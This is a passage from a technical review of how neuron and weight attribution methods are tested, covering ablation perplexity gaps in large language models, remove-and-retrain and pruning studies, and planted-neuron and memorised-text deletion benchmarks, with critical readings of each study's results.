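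Perplexities this large don't show how much more important one set of deleted rows is than another. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 128,256. Anything higher is worse than uniform guessing, and how much higher reflects how confidently the broken model predicts wrong tokens. Deleting the first 5% of rows in MoRF order already raises perplexity to 611,000 for LRP, 653,000 for IG and 715,000 for mean activation, so this first block is too large to show which ranking found the vital rows soonest.

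Random deletion has a gap of −117,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, −5.1 million in Qwen3-8B and −3 billion in Gemma-3-12B. Their defence of the metric is that a random ranking should have a gap near zero, because any general shock from deleting rows affects both orders equally and cancels in the subtraction. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so small differences in loss become very large differences in perplexity. At the 5% rate in Llama, deleting random rows gave a perplexity of 5,647 in the LeRF run and 101 in the MoRF run, although both were averages over three random draws.

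A simple fix is to subtract losses instead of perplexities, which amounts to taking the logarithm of the perplexity ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, this gives 10.1 for the consensus, 9.6 for IG, 9.2 for LRP, 1.9 for mean activation, 1.0 for Wanda, 0.7 for magnitude and −0.2 for random. In Qwen3-8B, magnitude drops to 5.4, well below IG's 11.7 and LRP's 10.9. The attribution methods now lead for a sensible reason, but the MoRF part of the gap still comes from collapsed models, so the LeRF curve at low rates is better evidence than any version of the gap.

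### How much comes from choosing the right layers

Eswar and colleagues ran layer-matched controls for LRP and IG, which change how to interpret LRP's result. They also averaged LRP's ranks with a shuffled copy of IG's ranks to check whether averaging alone explains the success of the consensus. The table gives LeRF perplexities at 30%.

| Deleted rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
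| Random, with LRP's count per layer | 459 | 649 |
| IG | 98 | 229 |
| Random, with IG's count per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP-IG consensus | 66 | 187 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled IG ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Random, from the whole network | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

In both models, deleting the rows LRP ranked lowest did more harm than deleting the same number of random rows from each layer. LRP's large advantage over fully random deletion at this end of the ranking therefore comes from avoiding fragile layers. Within layers, its choice of dispensable rows was no better than chance. IG's choice was better than chance within layers, where random rows did 13 to 14 times as much damage as the rows IG ranked lowest.

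Averaging LRP with shuffled ranks also improved on LRP, from 830 to 119 in Llama. A row can enter the deleted 30% only if its two normalised ranks add up to less than about 0.77, so rows in the top fifth of LRP's list are never deleted. The noise spreads the deletions over the rest of the list and leaves many of the lowest-ranked rows in place. The improvement suggests that some of those rows are vital. The consensus does better still, so IG's real ranks contribute more than noise would. But IG alone reaches 98, and adding LRP improves on that only modestly.

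As a control, deleting only the intersection, the rows that both LRP and IG place in their bottom 30%, gave a perplexity of 10.7 in Llama, almost the same as the intact model, and 20.9 in Qwen. But the intersection has fewer rows than either list. Based on the published overlap between LRP and IG, it probably contains about 20% of all rows in Llama, so the fair comparison is with the consensus at 20%, which gives a perplexity of 30.0.

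Deleting the 5% of rows with the lowest consensus rank raised perplexity to 12.6, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.7 reported for deleting the intersection. Practically all of those rows must also be in the intersection, because a very low average rank requires two low ranks. It would be odd if deleting them along with another 15% of rows did less damage, so the set deleted to get 10.7 may have been much smaller than 20%. Until its size is known, the result supports treating agreement between methods as a sign that rows are safe to delete, but it doesn't show that 30% of a model can be deleted this way.

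Differences in set size also undermine the claim that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal. Deleting the rows in LRP's bottom 30% but outside IG's gave a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 66 for the consensus. But by the same overlap figures, those rows make up only about 10% of the network, and deleting 10% by consensus gives a perplexity of 16.2.

### Why LRP and IG swap places

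In Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, IG does better than LRP in LeRF order but worse in MoRF order. The methods can swap places because the two orders test opposite ends of the list. A single vital row near the bottom can ruin the LeRF result, whereas MoRF deletion succeeds once it removes enough vital rows, even if it misses many others. LRP could therefore be good at finding important rows but bad at identifying unimportant ones, and the layer-matched control supports the latter. Redundancy can also cause a swap, as it did in the three-unit network.

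The evidence for LRP's lead in MoRF order is weak, though. LRP is ahead at 10%, behind at 15%, ahead from 20% to 30% and behind again at 35%, and the model has collapsed at all of these points. In LeRF order, by contrast, IG has the lower perplexity at every rate from 5% to 90%. The pattern also differs in other models. At 30%, LRP leads in both orders in Llama-3.2-1B, IG leads in both in Gemma-3-12B, and in Llama-3.2-3B LRP leads in LeRF order and IG in MoRF order.

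This also explains how LRP could do poorly here when RelP did well on agreement, even though the two methods share most of their rules. RelP had to rank a few hundred useful neurons at the top of a very long list. Pruning depends on the bottom of the list, and a method that ranks most of the important units highly can still place a few of them there.

### Stable rankings and interchangeable rows

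Wanda's ranking hardly changes between 8 and 128 passages, yet it still puts vital rows at the bottom. Its scores depend mostly on the weights, which don't change with the text. Its LeRF perplexity at 30% got worse with more data, rising from 197,000 to 360,000, while IG's fell from 123 to 98. LRP is the least stable of the five rankings, but it does far less LeRF damage than Wanda or mean activation. Measuring stability therefore can't replace the ablation test, although LRP also had the worst LeRF result of the three attribution rankings.

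Eswar and colleagues also used attribution to find rows whose deletion makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rows LRP selected raised the refusal rate on hate-related requests from 49% to 82%, and deleting IG's raised it to 84%. Yet of the rows in either method's top 1%, only about 6% were in both. Deleting layer-matched random rows gave a refusal rate of 27% on average, so nearly disjoint sets can have similar effects, though not every set has that effect.

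Some of that disjointness may come from counting rows instead of neurons. Each MLP neuron in these models has a gate row and an up row, and its activation is a product that becomes zero when either row is deleted. If LRP selects a neuron's gate row and IG selects its up row, the selections don't overlap, even though deleting either row has the same effect. Gate and up rows make up two thirds of all rows in Llama-3.1-8B, so overlap between rankings should be measured by neuron as well as by row.

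## Removing units and retraining the network

Retraining the network before measuring the damage can keep unfamiliar activations from distorting an ablation test. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for pixels in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, calling it ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with a mean value, then trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images, five times per setting. When they removed 90% of ImageNet pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information. After retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients or integrated gradients reduced accuracy no more than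 removing random pixels, although both methods had seemed to work without retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is itself biased towards blurry attributions.

The version for hidden units runs as follows:

1. Score every unit on many inputs and average the scores into one ranking.
2. Set the top $k$ units to zero and hold them there.
3. Retrain the remaining weights on the original training data for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data).
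4. Measure accuracy on held-out data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with layer-matched random sets, and repeat everything with several seeds.

Let $A(S)$ be the accuracy after removing the set $S$ and retraining, $T_k$ the top $k$ units, and $R$ a layer-matched random set. A ranking does better than chance if

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_R[A(R)] - A(T_k) > 0$$

Pruning studies usually remove units in LeRF order instead, so a good ranking should keep more accuracy than random removal.

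### What a network can relearn

Retraining a network after removing a hidden unit tests whether the network can replace that unit, not whether the trained network relied on it. The input still holds everything the unit used, so other units can learn to compute the same thing. By contrast, when a pixel is removed from the training data, a new network can recover its content only from other pixels that correlate with it.

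The three-unit network $F = \min(1, a+b) + 0.3c$ shows the difference. Suppose two independent on-off inputs $u$ and $v$ feed the layer, with $a = b = u$ and $c = v$, so the output is $u + 0.3v$. The network is retrained to reproduce this output on the four possible inputs. The table gives the smallest mean squared error that retraining can reach if it can also adjust the output weights and an added constant.

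| Units removed | No retraining | Only output weights retrained | All remaining weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.695 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

Without retraining, removing $a$ and $b$ does eleven times as much damage as removing $c$. With full retraining the difference disappears, because $c$ learns to compute $u + 0.3v$ alone, so the last column shows only that the layer needs at least one unit. In the middle column $c$ still computes $v$, which carries no information about $u$, so the network can adjust to the loss of $a$ and $b$ but can't recover $u$. Removing $a$ alone still scores zero in this version, as it does in single ablation.

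Retraining from scratch, as ROAR does, would not test a ranking of units within a layer. A pixel has a fixed place in the image, but the hidden units of a layer are interchangeable before training. Removing 100 filters from a layer of 512 and drawing new random weights gives the same kind of network whichever 100 are removed, so only the number of units per layer can affect the result. Units remain distinguishable only if they keep their trained weights, or at least their initial weights.

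Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) observed relearning directly in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they activate on place names and on other words, and zeroed the top half. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had responded to "1970" and "Bronze" now responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

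This is good evidence of relearning, but it does little to support the ranking. In a second model, DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues also removed random neurons. That lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, whereas removing the top-ranked half lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. After eight epochs of retraining, the random version had reached 0.453 and the ranked version 0.507. This may be because the two methods removed neurons from different layers. Only 1% of the top-ranked half came from layer 0, so ranked removal left that layer almost intact, while random removal took about half of it. Removing the same number of neurons from each layer as the ranked method, but choosing them at random, would show whether the ranking does any better than chance within layers.

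### Random filters recover almost as well as ranked ones

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, compared random removal with six ranking criteria on VGG-16, which had 69% accuracy on ImageNet before pruning. They removed the same fraction of filters from each layer, so their random control is layer-matched. They pruned from the last layer to the first, retraining for one epoch after each layer, and then trained the whole pruned network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the data. The last column of the table shows the results of using all the data for the final stage.

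| Criterion | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Entropy of activation | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% | 66.4% |
| Gradient size | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Only weight size beat random removal in every column, and more training data cut its lead at 50% removal from 2.4 points to 0.6. On ResNet-50, random removal was slightly ahead of weight size in all six comparisons. The gradient criterion, which averages the size of the loss gradient for each filter's weights, is the closest to an attribution method, and it finished below random removal throughout. It also finished below random removal when Mittal and colleagues pruned the network for 52 chosen classes and computed the gradients only on images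 of those classes. At 50% removal, accuracy was 79.5% with the gradient criterion and 82.0% with random removal. But the criterion ignores the size of the activation, so these results don't show how gradient times activation would do.

Relearning can't fully explain these ties. Before any retraining, removing units at random did no more damage than removing them by the ranked criteria, except in the first four layers, where removing them by weight size did less damage. Some of these rankings may have been poor.

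Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) tested better criteria in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*. One of their six ablates each channel in turn and measures the KL divergence, and another uses gradient times weight. They drew 100 random allocations of how many channels to keep in each layer, used the criterion to choose the channels within each layer, and retrained the most promising networks. On ResNet-50 with about 30% of the computation removed, the six error rates lay between 24.33% and 24.77%. Exact single-channel ablation gave 24.66%, and a simple measure of weight size gave the lowest error. Retraining ResNet-50 for 100 epochs instead of 25 lowered the error by 0.75 points, more than the whole spread between criteria. The results show that the criteria are hard to tell apart after long retraining, but they don't show whether the criteria beat chance,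 because Li and colleagues never chose the channels themselves at random.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared retraining a pruned network with training the same small architecture from random weights. Keeping the filters with the largest weights in VGG-16 and retraining them gave 93.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training from random weights gave 93.62% with as many epochs as the original network had, and 93.78% with as much computation. Keeping the filters that the criterion had marked as important therefore gave the small network no advantage. However, *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adapt the weights and the choice of units together during training, do beat training from random weights.

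The same pattern appears in language models. *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?* (Santacroce, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that random pruning of the feed-forward layers in GPT-type models did about as well as the best established methods. They attribute this to those methods ignoring how distinctive each neuron is and so keeping neurons that duplicate one another.

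### Attribution methods under retraining

Few studies have tested unit attribution methods this way, and none seems to have tested conductance. In the closest study, *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) compared LRP with gradient times activation, gradient size and weight size. They removed the 5% of filters with the lowest scores, retrained the network, scored the filters again and repeated the process. The table gives test accuracy after retraining for five of their comparisons.

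| Network, data and share removed | Intact | LRP | Gradient × activation | Gradient | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 30% | 91.04% | 93.42% | 93.29% | 93.05% | 93.36% |
| VGG-16, Event 8, 55% | 95.95% | 93.29% | 91.79% | 90.55% | 90.19% |
| VGG-16, flowers, 70% | 82.26% | 74.59% | 72.11% | 70.53% | 71.84% |
| ResNet-50, Event 8, 55% | 96.17% | 94.22% | 87.55% | 86.38% | 88.27% |
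| ResNet-50, cats and dogs, 60% | 98.42% | 98.03% | 96.33% | 93.13% | 97.02% |

LRP leads in every row, barely on CIFAR-10 and by about 6 points for ResNet-50 on Event 8. In a separate test on three ImageNet classes without retraining, LRP's lead over gradient times activation reached 10 points on VGG-16, 52 on ResNet-50 and 62 on ResNet-18. Retraining probably narrows the gaps between methods but doesn't always close them.

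Part of LRP's lead may come from which layers it prunes. In VGG-16, pruning with LRP removed filters mainly from later layers, while pruning with the gradient methods removed more from earlier ones, and Yeom and colleagues report no layer-matched random control. Network size is a less likely explanation. On Event 8, the ResNet-50 pruned with LRP needed 25% more computation than the one pruned with gradient times activation, but the one pruned by weight size was at least as large as LRP's and still scored 6 points lower. Yeom and colleagues rescored the filters after each round of retraining, so the accuracies measure a whole pruning procedure rather than a single ranking. LRP's good result for the lowest-ranked filters contrasts with its result on Llama-3.1-8B, where its choice of dispensable rows was no better than chance within layers, though the two studies used different LRP rules on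 very different networks.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, tested groups of neurons instead of single ones. They score a group together with the class label, $n$ variables in all, by its O-information:

$$\Omega(Z) = (n-2)H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z\setminus Z_j)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $Z\setminus Z_j$ is the group without variable $j$. Positive values mean that the variables mostly repeat each other (redundancy), and negative values mean that they are informative mostly in combination (synergy). If the label is the exclusive-or of two independent on-off neurons that are each on half the time, $\Omega = 2 - 3 = -1$. If both neurons copy the label, $\Omega = 1 + 0 = 1$. The score thus identifies the exclusive-or pair, whose neurons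 rank last when scored by individual mutual information.

Clauw and colleagues trained 20 digit classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer they kept the most synergistic group, retrained it from initial weights and froze the other neurons. Accuracy fell less than with random groups, while groups chosen by individual mutual information did about as well as random ones. This supports scoring neurons jointly, with two reservations. The groups were selected using O-information computed from the activations and labels of the test set, which gave the selection an advantage if accuracy was also measured there. The frozen neurons also stayed in the network, and if they kept their random weights, they still passed on a fixed mixture of their inputs that the trained neurons could use.

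### Do the largest weights matter most?

*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) combines ablation, perturbation and retraining on the image classifiers LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so the study is about connections rather than units.

They first ablated weights one at a time. On CIFAR-10, just over 25% of the weights in the top tenth by effect on accuracy were also in the top tenth by size, compared with 10% expected by chance. They caution that removing one weight from a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, which would lower the overlap even if weight size were a good guide to a weight's effect. Next they perturbed each tenth of the weights by the same amount. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a constant to the largest tenth lowered accuracy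 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth.

For the retraining test, they zeroed one tenth of the weights and trained the rest for 20 epochs. The Adam optimiser's momentum from earlier steps can move a weight even when its gradient is blocked, so they also reset the removed weights to zero after every update. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets recovered from the loss of any tenth except the largest. Without the largest tenth, both networks stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance level. Most of the harm came from removing a narrow band near the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully when other bands within the largest tenth were removed.

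Chen and colleagues suggest that lost capacity may be part of the reason. That seems unlikely to be enough, since 90% of the weights could still train and much smaller networks learn CIFAR-10 from scratch. Batch normalisation is another possible cause. It multiplies each channel by a learned scale that usually starts at 1, far above a typical convolution weight. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 of these scales among 11 million weights, or 0.04%. If the ranking included them, they would fall in the top 0.1%, and holding them at zero would permanently shut off every channel. This would fit the result for LeNet-5, which traditionally has no batch normalisation and stayed above chance. But this is only a guess, because the paper defines its weights by filter and position, which suggests that the ranking left the scales out.

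The paper also describes the loss inconsistently, as 10–20% below baseline, as a collapse to chance, and as equal to the random-ablation baseline. If removing a random tenth did as much damage, the largest weights would matter no more than a random selection. The paper gives no variance estimates to help decide which description is right. The recovery after losing the other nine tenths is more believable because it fits the pruning results.

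### Retraining budget, frozen layers and seeds

Without retraining, the test is an ordinary ablation curve, and after a great deal of retraining it mostly measures whether the remaining architecture can learn the task. A ranking can make a difference only between these extremes, and that period may be short. In VGG-16, accuracy peaked within two epochs of retraining on a tenth of the data for almost all criteria. It therefore makes sense to record accuracy from the first steps of retraining and compare how quickly it recovers as well as its final value.

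Freezing the ranked layer and everything before it limits relearning, because the surviving units compute what they did before the removal and only later layers can adapt. This corresponds to the middle column of the three-unit table. Freezing works less well in a transformer, where information also bypasses the layer, so later layers could relearn the missing computation from the running state.

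Each method needs several training seeds because the differences between methods are small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the standard deviation over five seeds ranged from 0.09 to 0.43 points. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and five runs per method, the standard error of a difference is $0.2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.13$ points, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. LRP's lead over weight size on CIFAR-10 was 0.06. The random control needs new draws of units as well as new training seeds, since one lucky draw can look like a good ranking. Testing one ranking and five random sets at five removal levels, with five seeds each, takes 150 training runs. That is a strong incentive to accept the argument of Eswar and colleagues that subtracting one removal order from the other makes retraining unnecessary.

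## Planting information in chosen neurons

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) introduces INJ (injection), a planted-neuron test for language models. It pairs INJ with DEL (deletion), a test that uses text the models memorised during pretraining.

INJ relies on how an MLP block produces its output, $o = \sum_i h_i v_i$. Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is its value vector, the list of its outgoing weights. Training $v_i$ changes what neuron $i$ contributes to the output and leaves the other neurons in the block alone. The procedure is:

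1. Take a one-sentence definition of something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data are older than that.
2. Pick 1% or 0.1% of all value vectors at random, across all layers.
3. Train only those vectors on the sentence until the loss is below 0.05, which means a typical probability of about 95% for each correct token.
4. Score every neuron with the method under test and take the top $k$% in each layer.
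5. Compute recall, the share of planted neurons that are in this selection.

Chang and colleagues repeated this for 156 sentences, each time with a fresh copy of the model and a new random choice of neurons. Guessing neurons at random gives a recall of $k$%.

### Three scoring rules and two learned masks

Zero-Out ablates every neuron, one at a time, and scores each by the rise in loss on the memorised text. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 neurons, and scoring them for one text took 8.5 hours on one graphics card, so there are no Zero-Out results for that model. The activation method takes 0.3 seconds. It scores each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the length of its value vector and averaging over the text.

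The version of integrated gradients (IG) in this study moves all the activations of one layer together from zero to their actual values, and accumulates the slope of the correct token's probability $P$:

$$A_i = h_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}\bigg|_{\alpha h}d\alpha$$

Unlike conductance, this leaves the real input fixed and treats the layer as if it were the input.

The other two methods come from pruning, and they learn the scores. **Slimming** multiplies each activation by a mask value $m_i$, which starts at 1 and can fall as low as 0. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the masks to minimise

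$$\ell(x) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the memorised text. The penalty pushes every mask value towards zero, and only neurons that help to keep the loss low resist it. The final mask value is the neuron's score.

Slimming tends to leave many masks at fractional values, although the user can only keep a neuron or drop it. **Hard Concrete** therefore makes the masks nearly binary. Each neuron has a learned parameter $q_i$, and each training step draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

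$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log q_i\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A small $\beta$ puts most draws close to 0 or 1. The method then stretches the range slightly and clips it, so exact zeros and ones occur. Its penalty is the expected number of neurons that stay on, and the score is $\sigma(\log q_i)$. On Pythia-6.9B, Slimming takes about 12 seconds per text and Hard Concrete about a minute, against 43 minutes for IG.

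The three-unit network $F=\min(1,a+b)+0.3c$ shows how the masks differ. The loss here is the squared distance from the original output of 1.3, with a small $\lambda$. Slimming lowers the masks of $a$ and $b$ together until they sum to about 1, so each ends near 0.5 while $c$ stays near 1. Hard Concrete can lower the penalty further by switching off $a$ or $b$ completely, so it should keep $c$ and only one of the two. Ranking the two kept units first is best for insertion and worst for deletion. Learned masks favor a small set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the output, so they may leave out a planted neuron that another neuron can replace.

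### How many planted neurons the methods recover

The table gives recall in percent when the share of neurons selected equals the share planted. The rows are ordered by the number of planted neurons.

| Model and share planted | Neurons planted | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | IG | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1% | 37 | 56.4 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT2-XL, 0.1% | 307 | 47.5 | 35.4 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
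| Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% | 328 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2, 1% | 369 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% | 524 | 46.4 | 48.5 | – | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT2-XL, 1% | 3,072 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1% | 3,277 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1% | 5,243 | 36.8 | 39.9 | – | 12.8 | 7.9 |

Every method beats chance (1.0% or 0.1%), and the learned masks do best in every row. With 1% planted, all methods except activations have much lower recall in the three larger models than in GPT-2. But 1% of a larger model is also many more neurons. In the four rows with 307 to 524 planted neurons, one for each model, Hard Concrete's recall is between 46% and 50%. So for this method, at least, most of the drop seems to come from spreading one sentence over thousands of neurons, not from model size itself.

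The recall figures in the first row are better than they look, because even a perfect ranking would reach just under 80%. A selection of 0.1% takes only three neurons from each layer of GPT-2, and some layers happen to contain more than three planted ones. With a selection of 0.5%, Slimming reaches 94.4% recall and Hard Concrete 93.7%. Choosing new random neurons and doubling the number of sentences changed the GPT-2 results by about two percentage points at most.

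The order of the three methods ranked below the masks is unstable. Zero-Out beats IG on GPT-2 but loses to it on Pythia-2.8B. Activations come last in both GPT-2 models but beat IG in both Pythia models when 0.1% of neurons are planted. When 0.5% of neurons are selected on Pythia-2.8B, activations recover 52.5% of the planted neurons, IG 30.2% and Zero-Out 26.6%. The two benchmarks therefore agree only on the broad pattern, although Chang and colleagues write that both rank the five methods in the same order.

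The activation score may succeed because of a side effect of planting. When only a few value vectors have to store a whole sentence, training must change each of them more, which probably makes them longer. The score includes the value vector's length, so it would rise whether or not the model depends on the neuron. Ranking neurons by vector length alone would be a simple control.

Ranking the neurons from all layers in one list generally lowered recall, which Chang and colleagues attribute to higher scores in the bottom layers. On GPT2-XL, with information planted in 0.1% of neurons, IG's recall fell from 13.8% to 2.5%. Zero-Out's recall hardly changed (14.3% and 14.7%), so its scores seem to be comparable between layers.

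### Why exhaustive ablation misses planted neurons

Zero-Out has no approximation error, yet in GPT-2 with 1% planted, it misses three quarters of the neurons that training has just changed.

One reason is that the effect is diluted across many neurons. If 369 neurons together lower the loss on a sentence by 4, the average share is about 0.01, and an ordinary neuron that helps with English grammar can easily have a larger effect. This fits the table, where Zero-Out recovers 54% of 37 planted neurons but only 4% to 11% of about 3,000. Planted neurons may also compensate for one another, which ablating one neuron at a time can't detect.

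The test itself is a further reason. Planting changes a neuron's value vector from $v_i$ to $v_i+\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ holds the new information. Setting the neuron to zero removes $h_i(v_i+\Delta_i)$, which includes whatever the neuron did before. An untouched neuron can therefore rank above a planted one because the model's output actually depends on it more for this sentence, and INJ counts that as a mistake. A tester could measure what the planting added by restoring the old $v_i$, one neuron at a time, and leaving the rest of the network as it is.

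So low recall doesn't mean that Zero-Out's scores are wrong, because the neurons with the largest single effects and the neurons where training wrote the sentence are different sets. For the same reason, even if attribution patching estimated single effects perfectly, it could do badly on INJ.

### Deleting memorised text

DEL uses text that the model has already memorised instead of planting any. For each Pythia model, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages in which the model could reproduce 48 tokens almost word for word when given the 32 before them. For GPT2-XL they found 105 texts, mostly by hand, including famous quotations, software licences and the signs of the zodiac. They then set the top-ranked neurons in each layer to zero, except in the lowest layer, where removing neurons damages all memorised text. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model still predicts correctly.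 If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall on the target passage but not on the other memorised passages.

The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after dropping 0.5% of neurons per layer. Each cell lists the fall for the target passage, then the average fall for the other passages.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
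| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
| IG | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Hard Concrete makes Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the target tokens, but also an average of 14.7% of the tokens in other passages. Comparing methods at equal forgetting is fairer than at an equal number of neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, dropping only 0.1% of neurons, chosen by Hard Concrete, lowers accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others, close to IG's result at 0.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the drops are 29.0 and 3.7 points for Hard Concrete at 0.1%, and 30.3 and 2.1 for IG at 0.5%. Hard Concrete therefore needs about a fifth as many neurons as IG for similar forgetting, but it isn't clearly more specific to the target.

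The damage to other passages follows a pattern. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also hurt recall of other addresses, and the signs of the zodiac shared neurons with the order of the planets. DEL can't show whether the method failed to separate these texts or the model stores them together. The training loss for Slimming and Hard Concrete covers only the target passage, so it doesn't penalise choosing shared neurons. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) proposes a learned mask called BalancedSubnet, whose training also keeps the loss low on text that the model has not memorised.

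DEL supports INJ's main result, since the learned masks erase the most text in all three models. However, it does not support INJ's ranking of activations above IG on the Pythia models, because IG erases more of the target than activations do in every case. One would expect this if lengthened value vectors had helped activations in INJ.

### How good is the ground truth?

INJ counts every trained vector as part of the answer, but some may do nothing. In Pythia-6.9B, it trains 1% of value vectors, or about 21 million weights, for a single sentence, while in GPT-2, 0.1%, or about 28,000 weights, was enough. The training signal that reaches $v_i$ is proportional to the activation $h_i$, so a chosen neuron whose activation on the sentence is near zero gets almost no signal. An adaptive optimiser might enlarge the change to $v_i$, but the small activation would still multiply it when the model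 processes the sentence. Such a neuron contributes almost nothing, yet a method that correctly leaves it out loses recall.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that all planted neurons contribute. They lowered the planted share to 0.1%, partly to leave less spare capacity, and recall rose for every method even though the recall expected by chance fell tenfold. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many of the 0.1% matter. Restoring the neurons' old vectors in blocks would show how many do.

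The untouched neurons also matter, because the trained vectors can produce the sentence only if the frozen parts of the network recognise the context and activate the right neurons. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the planted location is still the only good place to remove the information. They trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions about invented authors, storing a tenth of the questions in a random 10% of value vectors. Then they tried to make the models forget those questions by updating either the planted vectors or a different random 10%. They used four unlearning methods and two measures on each model, and none of the 16 differences between the two locations was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31).

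Recall of planted neurons is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to edit a model by training. The other neurons may not have stored the answers, since training can suppress an answer at many points, for instance by adding a signal that cancels it later in the network. Chang and colleagues allowed only dropout in DEL because removing neurons gives much less freedom to do this than changing their weights.

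Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reach a similar conclusion with facts planted through a known set of parameters. Their localisation score identified that set almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Yet the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. But one type of intervention, a small add-on of trainable weights called LoRA, worked better for 35 of the 36 wherever the fact was stored, so the count of 17 mostly reflects how many facts happened to be stored in LoRA.

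In a separate experiment from the same paper, Qian and colleagues chose which value vectors to update by the predicted effect of the unlearning step. They did this for two similar unlearning objectives, and the two sets, equal in size, shared only about a quarter of their vectors. The right neurons for an edit therefore depend on the edit as well as on the fact.

### Does planting resemble ordinary learning?

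DEL gives some support to scattering a sentence over all layers. In GPT2-XL, dropping 0.1% of neurons in each of 47 layers erased much more of the target than dropping the same number in a single layer, except in the lowest layer tested, where recall of other passages was also badly damaged. But ordinary training updates every weight and probably relies most on neurons that are already active on the text, while random planting forces the model to use whichever neurons the tester drew. This could make planted neurons harder to find than natural ones.

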